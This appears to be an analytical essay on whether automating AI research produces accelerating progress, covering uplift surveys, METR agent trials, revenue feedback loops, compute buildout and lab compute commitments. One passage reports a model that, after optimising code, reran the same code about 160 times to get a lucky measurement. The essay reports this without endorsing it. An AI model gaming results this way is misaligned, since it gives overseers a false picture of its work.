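Tenfold growth, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough to reverse the conclusion. If the actual uplift is only twofold, the loop falls short of the threshold at either growth rate. If efficiency triples each year, the uplift over the 16 points would have to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

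The one cell above 1 combines numbers that fit together poorly. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If efficiency had also grown tenfold a year, a slope of 6.5 would have raised the index by about 25 points a year, but the best models have gained only about 15. Tenfold growth fits the index much better with the slope of about 4 found within model families, which makes the loop's strength 0.73 even with a fourfold uplift. The numbers in the cell could still be consistent, because little is known about training compute since 2024, and GPT-5 used less than its predecessor. If training compute had stopped growing, tenfold growth in efficiency and a slope of 6.5 would fit the index.

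The 9% combines figures from two different models. Opus 4.8 has the 16-point lead, but the staff who reported a fourfold uplift were using Claude Mythos Preview. The 9% is also an average over all 16 points, whereas the condition depends on the gain from the latest one. If AI was nearly useless for research until recently and then quickly became useful, the latest points may have been worth far more than 9% each. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

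Research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would make the return lower and the threshold higher. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6, in which the company reports that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, and it could now be anything from a tiny fraction to most of OpenAI's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues leave the rise out of their calibration because they expect the share is still low and their figure for efficiency growth dates from 2024.

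They also describe a way to estimate the gain per point from spending, without relying on people's own sense of their productivity. Earlier work on trading training compute for inference compute suggests that one index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. For a lab that divides its budget well, the gain in research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. If the share is 10%, each point adds 1.5% to 3%. For each point to add 15%, AI researchers would have to take up about half of the research budget using the 30% estimate, and all of it using the 15% estimate.

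By this method, a gain of 9% per point would need a share of at least 29%, which would be a remarkable change in so short a time. The 15% to 30% range combines a 2023 study with a separate estimate made on other tasks and models, so it could easily be out of date. Still, the method suggests watching how much of its research budget a lab spends on AI researchers, since a lab that spends half is much closer to the threshold than one that spends a tenth.

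### Evidence from outside the labs

METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 in which experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and others without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result is mainly of historical interest now because the tools have improved so much, but it is one of the reasons Cunningham and colleagues start from zero uplift.

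METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, covering more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, even the larger reduction means developers worked only about 1.2 times as fast with AI.

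METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably higher. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic users stayed out of the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruiting harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long a task took.

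From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, respondents gave lower median answers, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might spend an hour building a dashboard that would once have taken a week, and count this as a large speedup, even though the dashboard added little to the project.

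The value figure is closer to what the feedback loop requires, but there are good reasons to doubt it too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with good experiences of AI may have been keener to answer. Developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know this history of overestimation best, reported the smallest gains of any group, though they may have overcorrected for it.

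The same respondents put their uplift at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. If the index rises by 15 points a year, their reported uplift grew by about 3% per point over the past year, and they expect it to grow by 1.5% per point over the next. Their answers don't support the idea that each point raises uplift by more than the last. But people may be worse at forecasting than at remembering, and most of the respondents don't work at the labs whose feedback loop is in question.

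### What Anthropic's staff report

Labs have better access to the facts than outsiders, but so far they have mostly published opinions from small groups of employees. The fourfold figure comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's document describing the model's capabilities and risks. The company asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than without AI. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was about four. According to METR, the company polled 130 people on Slack, the workplace chat service.

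Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that "4x" is ambiguous. It could mean that AI helps as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI helps as much as having four times as many employees, which would be less useful. Or it could mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, even if the staff chose many of those tasks because AI made them easy. Redwood, which works on AI safety, guesses that the true speedup in the first sense is about 1.55x. Spread over 16 points, that is less than 3% per point.

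Even a true fourfold uplift wouldn't make research four times as fast, because experiments still need compute. For changes of less than about thirtyfold, Redwood uses a Cobb-Douglas formula with exponents of 0.55 on the speed of labour and 0.45 on experimental compute. Four times the labour speed on the same chips gives about 2.15 times the research speed. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be 1.75 times as fast. Redwood's own guess for the labour uplift is 1.55, which would make progress only about 18% faster. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the need for compute also affects their calibration, but they don't adjust for it. Replacing 4 with 2.15 in their calibration lowers the gain to about 5% per point and the strength of the loop to 0.31.

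Anthropic also estimates that overall progress is less than twice as fast. But it says that reaching a doubling this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observes, which would be about fortyfold. Redwood finds this hard to believe because, by its own formula, a 5.3-fold uplift would be enough, and a fortyfold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. Either Anthropic thinks extra labour is worth much less without extra compute, or it doesn't take the poll's fourfold figure literally. It hasn't published the model behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell which.

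The card's other evidence is mixed. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, built largely on internal benchmarks, its models' scores rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as before, depending on where Anthropic split the data. But when its staff interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, they said they had made those gains without much help from AI. Anthropic says the interviews are its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive.

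Anthropic adds that any acceleration visible in Mythos Preview's score would be due to the earlier models that helped build it. This is true but not very reassuring because, as Redwood notes, if weaker models had already sped up research that much, stronger ones should do more.

Its reports from daily use are more persuasive. In the first weeks, several employees claimed that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When others followed up, the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified. In another case, the model finished optimising some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning the same code to get a lucky measurement. Outside testers found the model much better than its predecessor at one machine-learning problem, where it rediscovered four of five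 unpublished insights and Claude Opus 4.6 found two. They also noted that the problem was unusually easy to check.

In a separate survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic had surveyed 16 people about the previous model, Opus 4.6, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the company based its judgement of the risk mainly on their answers.

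Those 16 people also put their uplift at about 2.5 times on average. If Mythos Preview were no more than three index points ahead of Opus 4.6, the rise from 2.5 to 4 would have been enough to meet the 15% threshold. But Anthropic polled different people each time and averaged their answers differently, so the rise may not be real.

Cunningham and colleagues cite two more reports from Anthropic. Engineers there merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time at choosing what to do next in a research project, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. The second result is more interesting because critics say AI models lack this kind of research judgement. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a model can write ten lines where an engineer would write three.

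In the card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic judged that the model wasn't close to substituting for the company's researchers and engineers and didn't cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. That threshold is two years of progress in one year, which differs from Cunningham and colleagues' test. A one-time uplift could double the pace of progress without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, and a feedback loop just above their threshold might take years to double it.

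### Agents working alone

In July 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure AI agents' contribution without relying on anyone's opinion. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that this took about 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour, and that each further 1% improvement now takes about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500.

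METR then gave agents built on six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a record from March 2026. It calculated each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero, because their apparent gains turned out to be noise. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting the training time by about 1.5%, with a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 came second, with a cut of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. The changes that the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted accounted for only about half of those gains, and he called most of what the agents did "fiddling with knobs". He liked one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading data, which it found by studying its own training logs.

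The horizon depends heavily on the cost of human work, which METR estimated from interviews with two contributors and from an AI model's guesses. If people can gain 1% for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. But the agents' gains of 1% to 1.5% don't depend on that estimate, and they are small compared with the 57% by which people had cut the training time since January 2025.

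This pattern helps explain why an agent can look superhuman on a benchmark and still add little to research. On two-thirds of the tasks in Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview beat the score expected from 40 hours of human work. METR suggests that agents quickly find the improvements within their reach and then run out, so a second run mostly finds the same ones. People start more slowly but keep finding new ideas. A lab that has already used its agents on a problem will therefore gain less from using them on it again than it would expect from their benchmark scores.

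METR tested agents without human partners, and a researcher working with an agent may do much better than either alone. Its setup was also wasteful, with experiments taking 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The Decoder points out that the test left out newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic claims wastes less effort on dead ends. METR expects the measure to stop working eventually, because the two curves will no longer cross once agents outperform people at every budget. If agents did that throughout AI research, it would amount to full automation by many definitions.

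As the time in the experiment fell from three minutes to one and a half, each 1% improvement took about the same amount of human labour, so ideas didn't get noticeably harder to find while efficiency doubled. In Jones's equation, that means a β near zero and a return to research far above 1. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its own data suggest that it doesn't. Before January 2025, most of the improvements were borrowed from existing research, and each 1% cost only about $200.

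One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Both contributors interviewed had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all of their records. For models this small, more thinking seems to help more than more compute, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to automate that thinking. At a frontier lab, where a single informative experiment can cost millions of dollars, more compute could easily help more.

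### The data labs could publish

Most of the uncertainty in the calibration is about facts that the labs already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside labs and how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and AI researchers. They also want direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI systems produce. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. It recommends that outside organisations track such measures too, with government support.

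The share of spending that goes to AI researchers would probably be the most useful number. Accountants can measure it, it doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity, and it gives the gain per index point fairly directly. OpenAI has published the share's growth but not its level. A rounded figure once or twice a year would reveal little about any particular project, though a company might worry about telling rivals how it divides its compute.

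Surveys would be more informative if labs wrote them more carefully. Redwood wants Anthropic to publish the exact question and say how seriously staff took it, and would prefer an outside group to run the interviews. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more soberly than the engineers who experience them.

A lab could also measure the gain per point directly by randomly assigning teams to an older or a newer model. Many developers refuse to work without AI, but they might accept last year's model. The two models would have to be more than one point apart, because a trial like METR's could not reliably detect even a 15% difference. If they were five points apart, the newer one would have to make research about 2.2 times as productive to reach the threshold. A gain of 9% per point would make research only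 about 1.5 times as productive, and 4% about 1.2 times. The trial would have to run for months to count finished research, and half of the lab's teams would work more slowly in the meantime.

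## How does revenue turn into more compute, and what limits that loop?

A better model earns more revenue, or persuades investors that it soon will, and the lab spends the money on compute for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop and leave it out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms. Building a new data centre takes much longer than adopting a new algorithm.

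The loop can run through one company or through the whole economy. A growing company can buy more chips without moving their price much, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. In the economy-wide version, AI raises total output, and some of the extra output is more chips. Growth also produces more data to train on.

### Two weak loops can make a strong one

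Take the earlier fading example, in which AI systems do all the research, β is 0.5 and λ is 0.35. On a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 11% longer than the last. Now let T be all of the lab's compute, and let it grow. Suppose that revenue rises by 0.5% for each 1% rise in effective compute, and that the lab spends a constant share of its revenue on new chips. Then

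dA/dt ∝ A^0.85 × T^0.35

dT/dt ∝ A^0.5 × T^0.5.

If algorithms never improved, each doubling of compute would take 41% longer than the last. So either loop would slow down by itself, but together they accelerate, because better algorithms bring in money for chips and more chips speed up the search for better algorithms. Once the two are growing in step, each doubling of efficiency takes about 8% less time than the one before.

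In this example, progress accelerates if

strength of the research loop + elasticity of revenue to effective compute > 1.

The research loop has a strength of 0.35/0.5 = 0.7, so any revenue elasticity above 0.3 brings the sum above 1, which is enough to keep progress from fading. At 0.2, the sum is 0.9 and progress still fades. Cunningham and colleagues' own condition is easier to meet, because in their model a larger training run also makes each AI researcher more capable. They also point out that the revenue loop could accelerate without better algorithms. In the example, that would take a revenue elasticity above 1.

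*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for explosive (faster than exponential) growth in an economy with many sectors, where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

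*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about the same research, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to make growth explosive. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. A task automated in research on computer hardware counts for about ten times as much as one in making final goods, because ideas for better hardware have run out much more slowly than ideas elsewhere. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

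The 13% figure depends on the generous assumption that the other 87% of tasks, which only people can do, never cap output. The model builds this in by combining tasks with a Cobb-Douglas formula. If those tasks did cap output, each additional AI worker would add less and less, and the acceleration would fade. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but they show that AI could still overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. Their six-year simulation leaves bottlenecks out, so it is probably too fast. They also note that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth. One of the four, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, but he did this research at the University of Virginia.

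Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration on its own: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates aren't independent support for the paper, since Forethought based them on mathematical work by two of the same economists. Producing more chips has the highest odds but involves building factories, so a lab hoping for an early lead would probably gain less from it than from the other two loops.

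### How strongly does revenue respond?

Cunningham and colleagues list five elasticities that someone would have to estimate before applying their condition to the real world:

- economic output to AI capabilities
- capabilities to training compute
- capabilities to data
- algorithmic improvements to experimental compute
- algorithmic improvements to inference compute

Only the effect of training compute on capabilities has a reasonable estimate, the slope of roughly 4 to 6.5 index points. The effect of capabilities on output may be the hardest to estimate. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. Consumers also seem to get far more value from chatbots than the companies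 collect in revenue, and the companies can't use the difference to buy chips.

The elasticity of revenue to effective compute can be estimated crudely for a single lab. The best models have been gaining 15 points a year, which at a slope of 6.5 corresponds to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which implies an elasticity of ln 3 / ln 10, or 0.48. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, which implies an elasticity of about 1. With the lower slope of 4, these elasticities fall to 0.29 and 0.61.

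On a literal reading of these numbers, the economic loop appears roughly as strong as the algorithmic one today. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration gave the algorithmic loop a strength of 0.56, or 0.31 after allowing for the compute that experiments need. Adding the economic loop's 0.48 gives 1.04, just above the threshold, or 0.79, below it. But not all of the revenue growth would recur with each new model. Some came from customers still discovering what older models could do, and some of Anthropic's may have come at rivals' expense.

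Labs fund most of their spending with outside money, which complicates the estimate further. Next year's compute therefore depends on how much a better model raises investors' expectations, which can rise or fall much faster than sales. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calculates that an AI data centre earns back its cost in about a year at current chip rental prices. The loop would be very strong if that lasted. But some of the renters are AI labs spending investors' money, so high rental prices don't prove that final customers are paying enough to sustain those prices.

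### Half for customers, half for research

Amodei gave Patel simplified accounts for a lab a year or two in the future. The lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half goes to training. The lab makes a $50 billion profit if it predicted demand correctly when it ordered the compute.

He described the present with different invented numbers. A model that cost $1 billion to train last year brings in $4 billion in revenue this year and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns a $2 billion profit over its lifetime. But the company is also spending $10 billion this year to train the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year. The $3 billion left after running costs would pay for a training run three times as large as the last one. The next run is ten times as large, so investors have to cover the other $7 billion.

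Amodei gave two arguments for why a lab might spend half on research. First, he argued that a lab without customers couldn't raise money or sign deals for next year's compute, while a lab that stopped training would fall behind and lose its customers. Second, he said that log-linear returns lead a lab to spend a moderate fraction on research, "not 5%, not 95%". The first argument rules out the extremes, but it would fit 20% or 80% as well as 50%.

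A simple model can test the claim about log-linear returns. Let B be the compute budget and R the part that goes to research. Suppose each unit of compute that serves customers earns an amount proportional to R^a, because customers pay more for a better model. The lab then wants to maximise

R^a × (B − R).

At the best division, moving a dollar between the two uses changes nothing, which happens when a(B − R) = R. The research share is therefore

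R/B = a/(1 + a).

If *a* is 1, the lab should spend half on research, as in Amodei's accounts. If customers paid in proportion to the length of task a model can finish, *a* would be about 0.45 and the research share 31%, based on the immediate effect of training compute that Whitfill and colleagues measured. Counting the better algorithms that eventually follow from more experiments would bring *a* close to 1 and the share close to half. A share in that range is therefore reasonable if the guess about what customers pay for is right.

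But log-linear returns produce the power law R^a only if customers' willingness to pay rises exponentially with index points. With a slope of 6.5 and an *a* of 1, each additional point must raise earnings per unit of compute by about 17%. The table compares this power law with two log-linear alternatives, with all three set so that a lab with $300 billion spends half on research.

| What each further multiplication of research spending adds | Best research spending with $300 billion | Best research spending with $1 trillion |
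|---|---|---|
| A fixed percentage to earnings per unit of compute served (*a* = 1) | $150 billion (50%) | $500 billion (50%) |
| A fixed amount to earnings per unit of compute served | $150 billion (50%) | about $350 billion (35%) |
| A fixed sum to the lab's total revenue | $150 billion (50%) | $150 billion (15%) |

In the last row, revenue is b log R + p(B − R), where p is what a unit of compute earns from customers. Revenue is highest when R is b/p, which doesn't depend on the budget B. A lab that triples its budget should therefore spend all the new money on serving customers, and its model will be no better than before. In the first row, the same lab should triple its research compute.

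Whether the trillion is worth having therefore depends heavily on customers' demand. If *a* is 1 and the lab can sell as much service as it likes without cutting its prices, 3.33 times the budget brings in 11 times the revenue, because the lab sells more units and the better model earns more on each. With an *a* of 0.45, revenue rises 5.7-fold, still more than in proportion. But a lab that offers several times as much service will probably have to cut its prices. If 1% more service brings in only 0.5% more revenue, the same *a* of 0.45 gives 3.1 times the revenue for 3.33 times the budget.

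### Should fast-growing labs spend more than half?

Patel objected that Amodei was treating the 50% as given. He argued that if progress is fast and more research speeds it up, a lab should spend more than half on research and go without the profit.

Amodei replied that raising research's share from 50% to 70% makes research only 1.4 times as large, so each dollar of the extra $20 billion is worth much less. At a slope of 6.5, putting 1.4 times the compute into training adds about 2.2 index points. In exchange, the lab gives up 40% of the compute that serves its customers, so the remaining 60% has to earn two-thirds more per unit to keep revenue level. That requires an *a* above 1.5, which seems high. Amodei's argument is therefore the stronger one for a lab that isn't growing.

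But Patel was asking about a lab that is growing, and there the model above leaves something out. This year's research produces the model that customers will use next year. If the lab then has three times as much compute serving customers, an improvement is worth three times as much as it would be today, while the sales the lab gives up are at today's scale. Holding everything else steady, the best share becomes

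3a/(1 + 3a),

which is 75% if *a* is 1 and 57% if *a* is 0.45. If the lab thought there was only an even chance that sales would triple, and otherwise expected no growth, the 3 would become 2 and the shares would be 67% and 47%.

Anthropic's actual share of about two-thirds in the first half of 2026 fits this version better than Amodei's figure of half. His accounts may still be right for a later period, since he told Patel he expected the industry to reach its profitable equilibrium once training growth had levelled off. The factor of three disappears at that point.

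### How much compute the industry would have to build

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Amodei gave Patel a similar rate in gigawatts. He guessed, from mental arithmetic, that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to 30 or 40 in 2027, then perhaps 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. His figures imply somewhat faster growth than Epoch's if chips keep doing more computation per watt.

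JPMorgan Chase's projection is much lower, at 122 gigawatts of new data centre capacity in total from 2026 to 2030, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*. On Amodei's numbers, the industry would pass that total during 2028. The bank made its projection in 2025 and may have been too cautious, but such a wide gap shows how little forecasters agree on what the industry can build.

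Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that price, $300 billion a year pays for 20 to 30 gigawatts, about twice what he thought the entire industry was adding in 2026. $1 trillion would pay for 67 to 100 gigawatts, and the top of that range is everything he expected the industry to build in 2028. The industry could not yet supply either lab in his question, however much money the lab had. Amodei told Patel that a still larger order, $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027, "can't be produced".

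One lab can grow faster than the industry by outbidding its rivals for chips. If all labs spend more at once and the supply can't keep up, they mostly raise the price. A rise in revenue can therefore buy a single lab much more compute, even when the same rise across all labs would add little to their total.

### Chips, power and local opposition

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, or 52 gigawatts a year. That is about half of what Amodei expected from the whole industry in 2028. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* examines what Altman's goal would require and finds that chip factories are cheap compared with what their products earn. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, invested about $150 billion over five years. Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have paid for the last three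 years of that investment.

The supply of chips is limited by the years it takes to build factories and the risk of building too many, rather than by a shortage of money. A manufacturer that prepares for demand to triple will have idle machines if demand only doubles. The makers of the fast memory that AI chips depend on face the same risk. Buyers can take on some of this risk by paying in advance.

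Power could be a harder limit. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so the 300 gigawatts that Amodei tentatively projected for 2029 would be more than half of that if the data centres ran at full load. The data centres would be spread over many countries and could generate some of their own power, but they would still need new power plants and grid connections on a scale that would take any country great effort to build in a single year.

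Local opposition can also stop data centres from being built. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting by The Economist that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, which is less than two years of OpenAI's compute spending at its 2026 level, and some of the developers have presumably built elsewhere. The delay may matter more than the lost capacity, because a lab whose data centre opens a year late has to sell an older model in the meantime.

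Labs can raise plenty of capital as long as investors expect growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute for a frontier training run now costs about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It warns that companies may cut back sharply if these investments fail to bring in revenue. Training compute, which has been growing about fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly. Progress would depend more on algorithms, but in Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress would slow too.

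### Running out of economy

Even if the industry solved all of these problems, it could eventually need more money than the economy can supply. Basil Halperin argues in a forthcoming paper, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that productivity may grow too slowly to pay for ever-larger investments in AI, so that the industry "runs out of GDP". Halperin also co-wrote the paper on explosive growth, and the two are compatible. Growth explodes if AI automates enough of the economy soon enough, and otherwise the size of the economy limits spending on AI.

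AI investment is still a small part of the American economy. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was 0.2% to 0.3% larger than it would have been if spending on data centres and computing equipment had followed its earlier trend. Vanguard, an asset manager, uses a different measure and finds that AI investment's share of GDP has risen by about 1.1 percentage points since the boom began, or roughly $330 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

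If spending on compute started at 1.1% of the American economy and tripled every year while the economy stayed the same size, it would reach 89% after four years. Falling prices would delay this only slightly. If a dollar bought 40% more computing each year, spending would have to grow only 2.4-fold a year to keep compute growing 3.3-fold, and it would reach about 80% after five years. The money comes from the whole world and the economy does grow, but each tripling would still take a much larger share. Spending would have to slow long before it reached these percentages, because people also need money for necessities such as food and housing.

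Amodei accepts this limit, and told Patel that "at some point you run out of money in the economy". Patel objected that the economy would grow too. Amodei replied that AI might raise economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, far below the growth of compute, so the economy would still eventually cap what labs can buy.

Suppose that spending on compute settles at a constant share of an economy growing 15% a year, and that a dollar still buys 40% more computing each year. Compute would then grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, they would double about every ten months, rather than every four months as they do today.

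## How much compute can a lab safely commit to buying?

A single lab can run out of money long before the economy does. It has to order compute before it knows what its customers will buy, because a data centre takes a year or two to build. It usually orders through compute commitments, contracts to pay for future capacity, often whether or not the lab uses it.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the company links the rise to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. On that schedule, between late 2024 and mid-2025 Anthropic would have ordered much of the compute it used in the second quarter of 2026. When it placed those orders, Anthropic could not have known that its revenue would grow about 20-fold, from an average of about $0.6 billion a quarter in the first half of 2025 to $11.6 billion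 in the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's customers commit to much less than Anthropic does. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's contracts with suppliers last from one to 20 years, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), and some of the capacity won't be available until 2028 or later.

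### Tenfold growth that comes a year late

Amodei described the danger to Patel with a hypothetical order. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached a pace of roughly $10 billion a year by the end of 2025. If that growth continued, the pace would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, for a total commitment of $5 trillion. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy.

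The table compares his order with one for $300 billion a year. It counts only compute, so the real gaps would be larger.

| Growth after 2025 | Revenue pace at the end of 2027 | Gap if the lab owes $1 trillion a year | Gap if it owes $300 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in both years | $1 trillion | none | none |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | $200 billion | none |
| Fivefold in both years | $250 billion | $750 billion | $50 billion |
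| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion | $200 billion |

The $800 billion case is the least convincing. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it and its selling shareholders raised over $107 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its annualized revenue was then about $68 billion. A lab with $800 billion in revenue, about twelve times as much, could probably raise the missing $200 billion, unless investors took the shortfall as a sign that growth was over. Amodei is surely right about the cases where the gap is $750 billion or $900 billion, which is seven or eight times what that listing raised.

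The smaller order isn't safe either, because a lab that owes $300 billion has the same $200 billion gap if growth comes a year late. Amodei's argument is a good reason not to bet on another year of tenfold growth, but a lab can't use it alone to decide how much to order.

### The newsvendor's order

Economists work this out with a standard model called the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one, and by evening the leftovers are worthless. Compute is similar because a lab can't store an idle hour on a chip and sell it later.

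In Amodei's simplified accounts, each dollar of serving compute, meaning compute used for customers, earns $3. A lab that orders a dollar too little misses $3 of revenue and saves $1, so buying too little costs it $2. A lab that orders a dollar too much loses that dollar. Let Q be the order and D the amount of serving compute that customers turn out to want. One more dollar is worth ordering as long as

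2 × P(D > Q) > 1 × P(D ≤ Q).

The two sides are equal when P(D ≤ Q) is 2/3. The lab should therefore buy enough to meet demand in two thirds of the possible outcomes, and accept that it will turn customers away in the rest. In general, with Cᵤ for the cost of buying a dollar too little and Cₒ for the cost of buying a dollar too much, the best order satisfies

P(D ≤ Q) = Cᵤ / (Cᵤ + Cₒ).

The 2/3 is also the lab's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. A lab with a higher margin can sensibly order more compute. Amodei made the same point to Patel, calling Anthropic's margins the buffer between buying too much and buying too little. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026. That margin would justify covering 85% of outcomes. But margins can shrink quickly. If competition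 halved prices in the $3 example, each dollar of compute would earn $1.50, and the lab should cover only a third of outcomes.

Leftover compute is also worth more than an unsold newspaper, because the lab can use it for research. Suppose the lab values each surplus dollar of compute at 50 cents. Buying a dollar too much then costs it only 50 cents, and it should buy enough to meet demand in 80% of outcomes. But the lab still owes the supplier the whole dollar in cash, and it can't pay this year's bill with better research.

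A lab that orders too little compute may be able to rent more at short notice. If renting costs $2 for compute that would have cost $1 in advance, the lab loses $1 instead of $2 by ordering too little, so it should order enough to meet its needs in only half of outcomes. This works only if somebody has spare capacity to rent, which is least likely when every lab is short at once.

### Adding a limit on the chance of ruin

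The newsvendor rule maximises average profit, so it allows a terrible result in some cases if the others make up for it. But a bankrupt lab can't make up its losses in later years, so it makes sense to add a limit on the chance of bankruptcy.

Suppose a lab has $100 billion in reserve and fails if it loses more than that in a year. It estimates a 20% chance of slow growth, a 40% chance of middling growth and a 40% chance of fast growth. The table shows its profit from serving customers, in billions of dollars.

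| Serving compute ordered | Slow: customers want $50 billion of compute | Middling: $150 billion | Fast: $500 billion | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 0 | +300 | +300 | 240 |
| $250 billion | −100 | +200 | +500 | 260 |
| $500 billion | −350 | −50 | +1,000 | 310 |

An order of $150 billion covers 60% of outcomes, which is less than two thirds, so the newsvendor rule sets the order at $500 billion. With that order, the lab has a 20% chance of losing $350 billion and failing. If the lab will accept at most a 10% chance of ruin, it must be able to survive slow growth, which limits its order to $250 billion. This limit halves the order but lowers average profit by only about a sixth.

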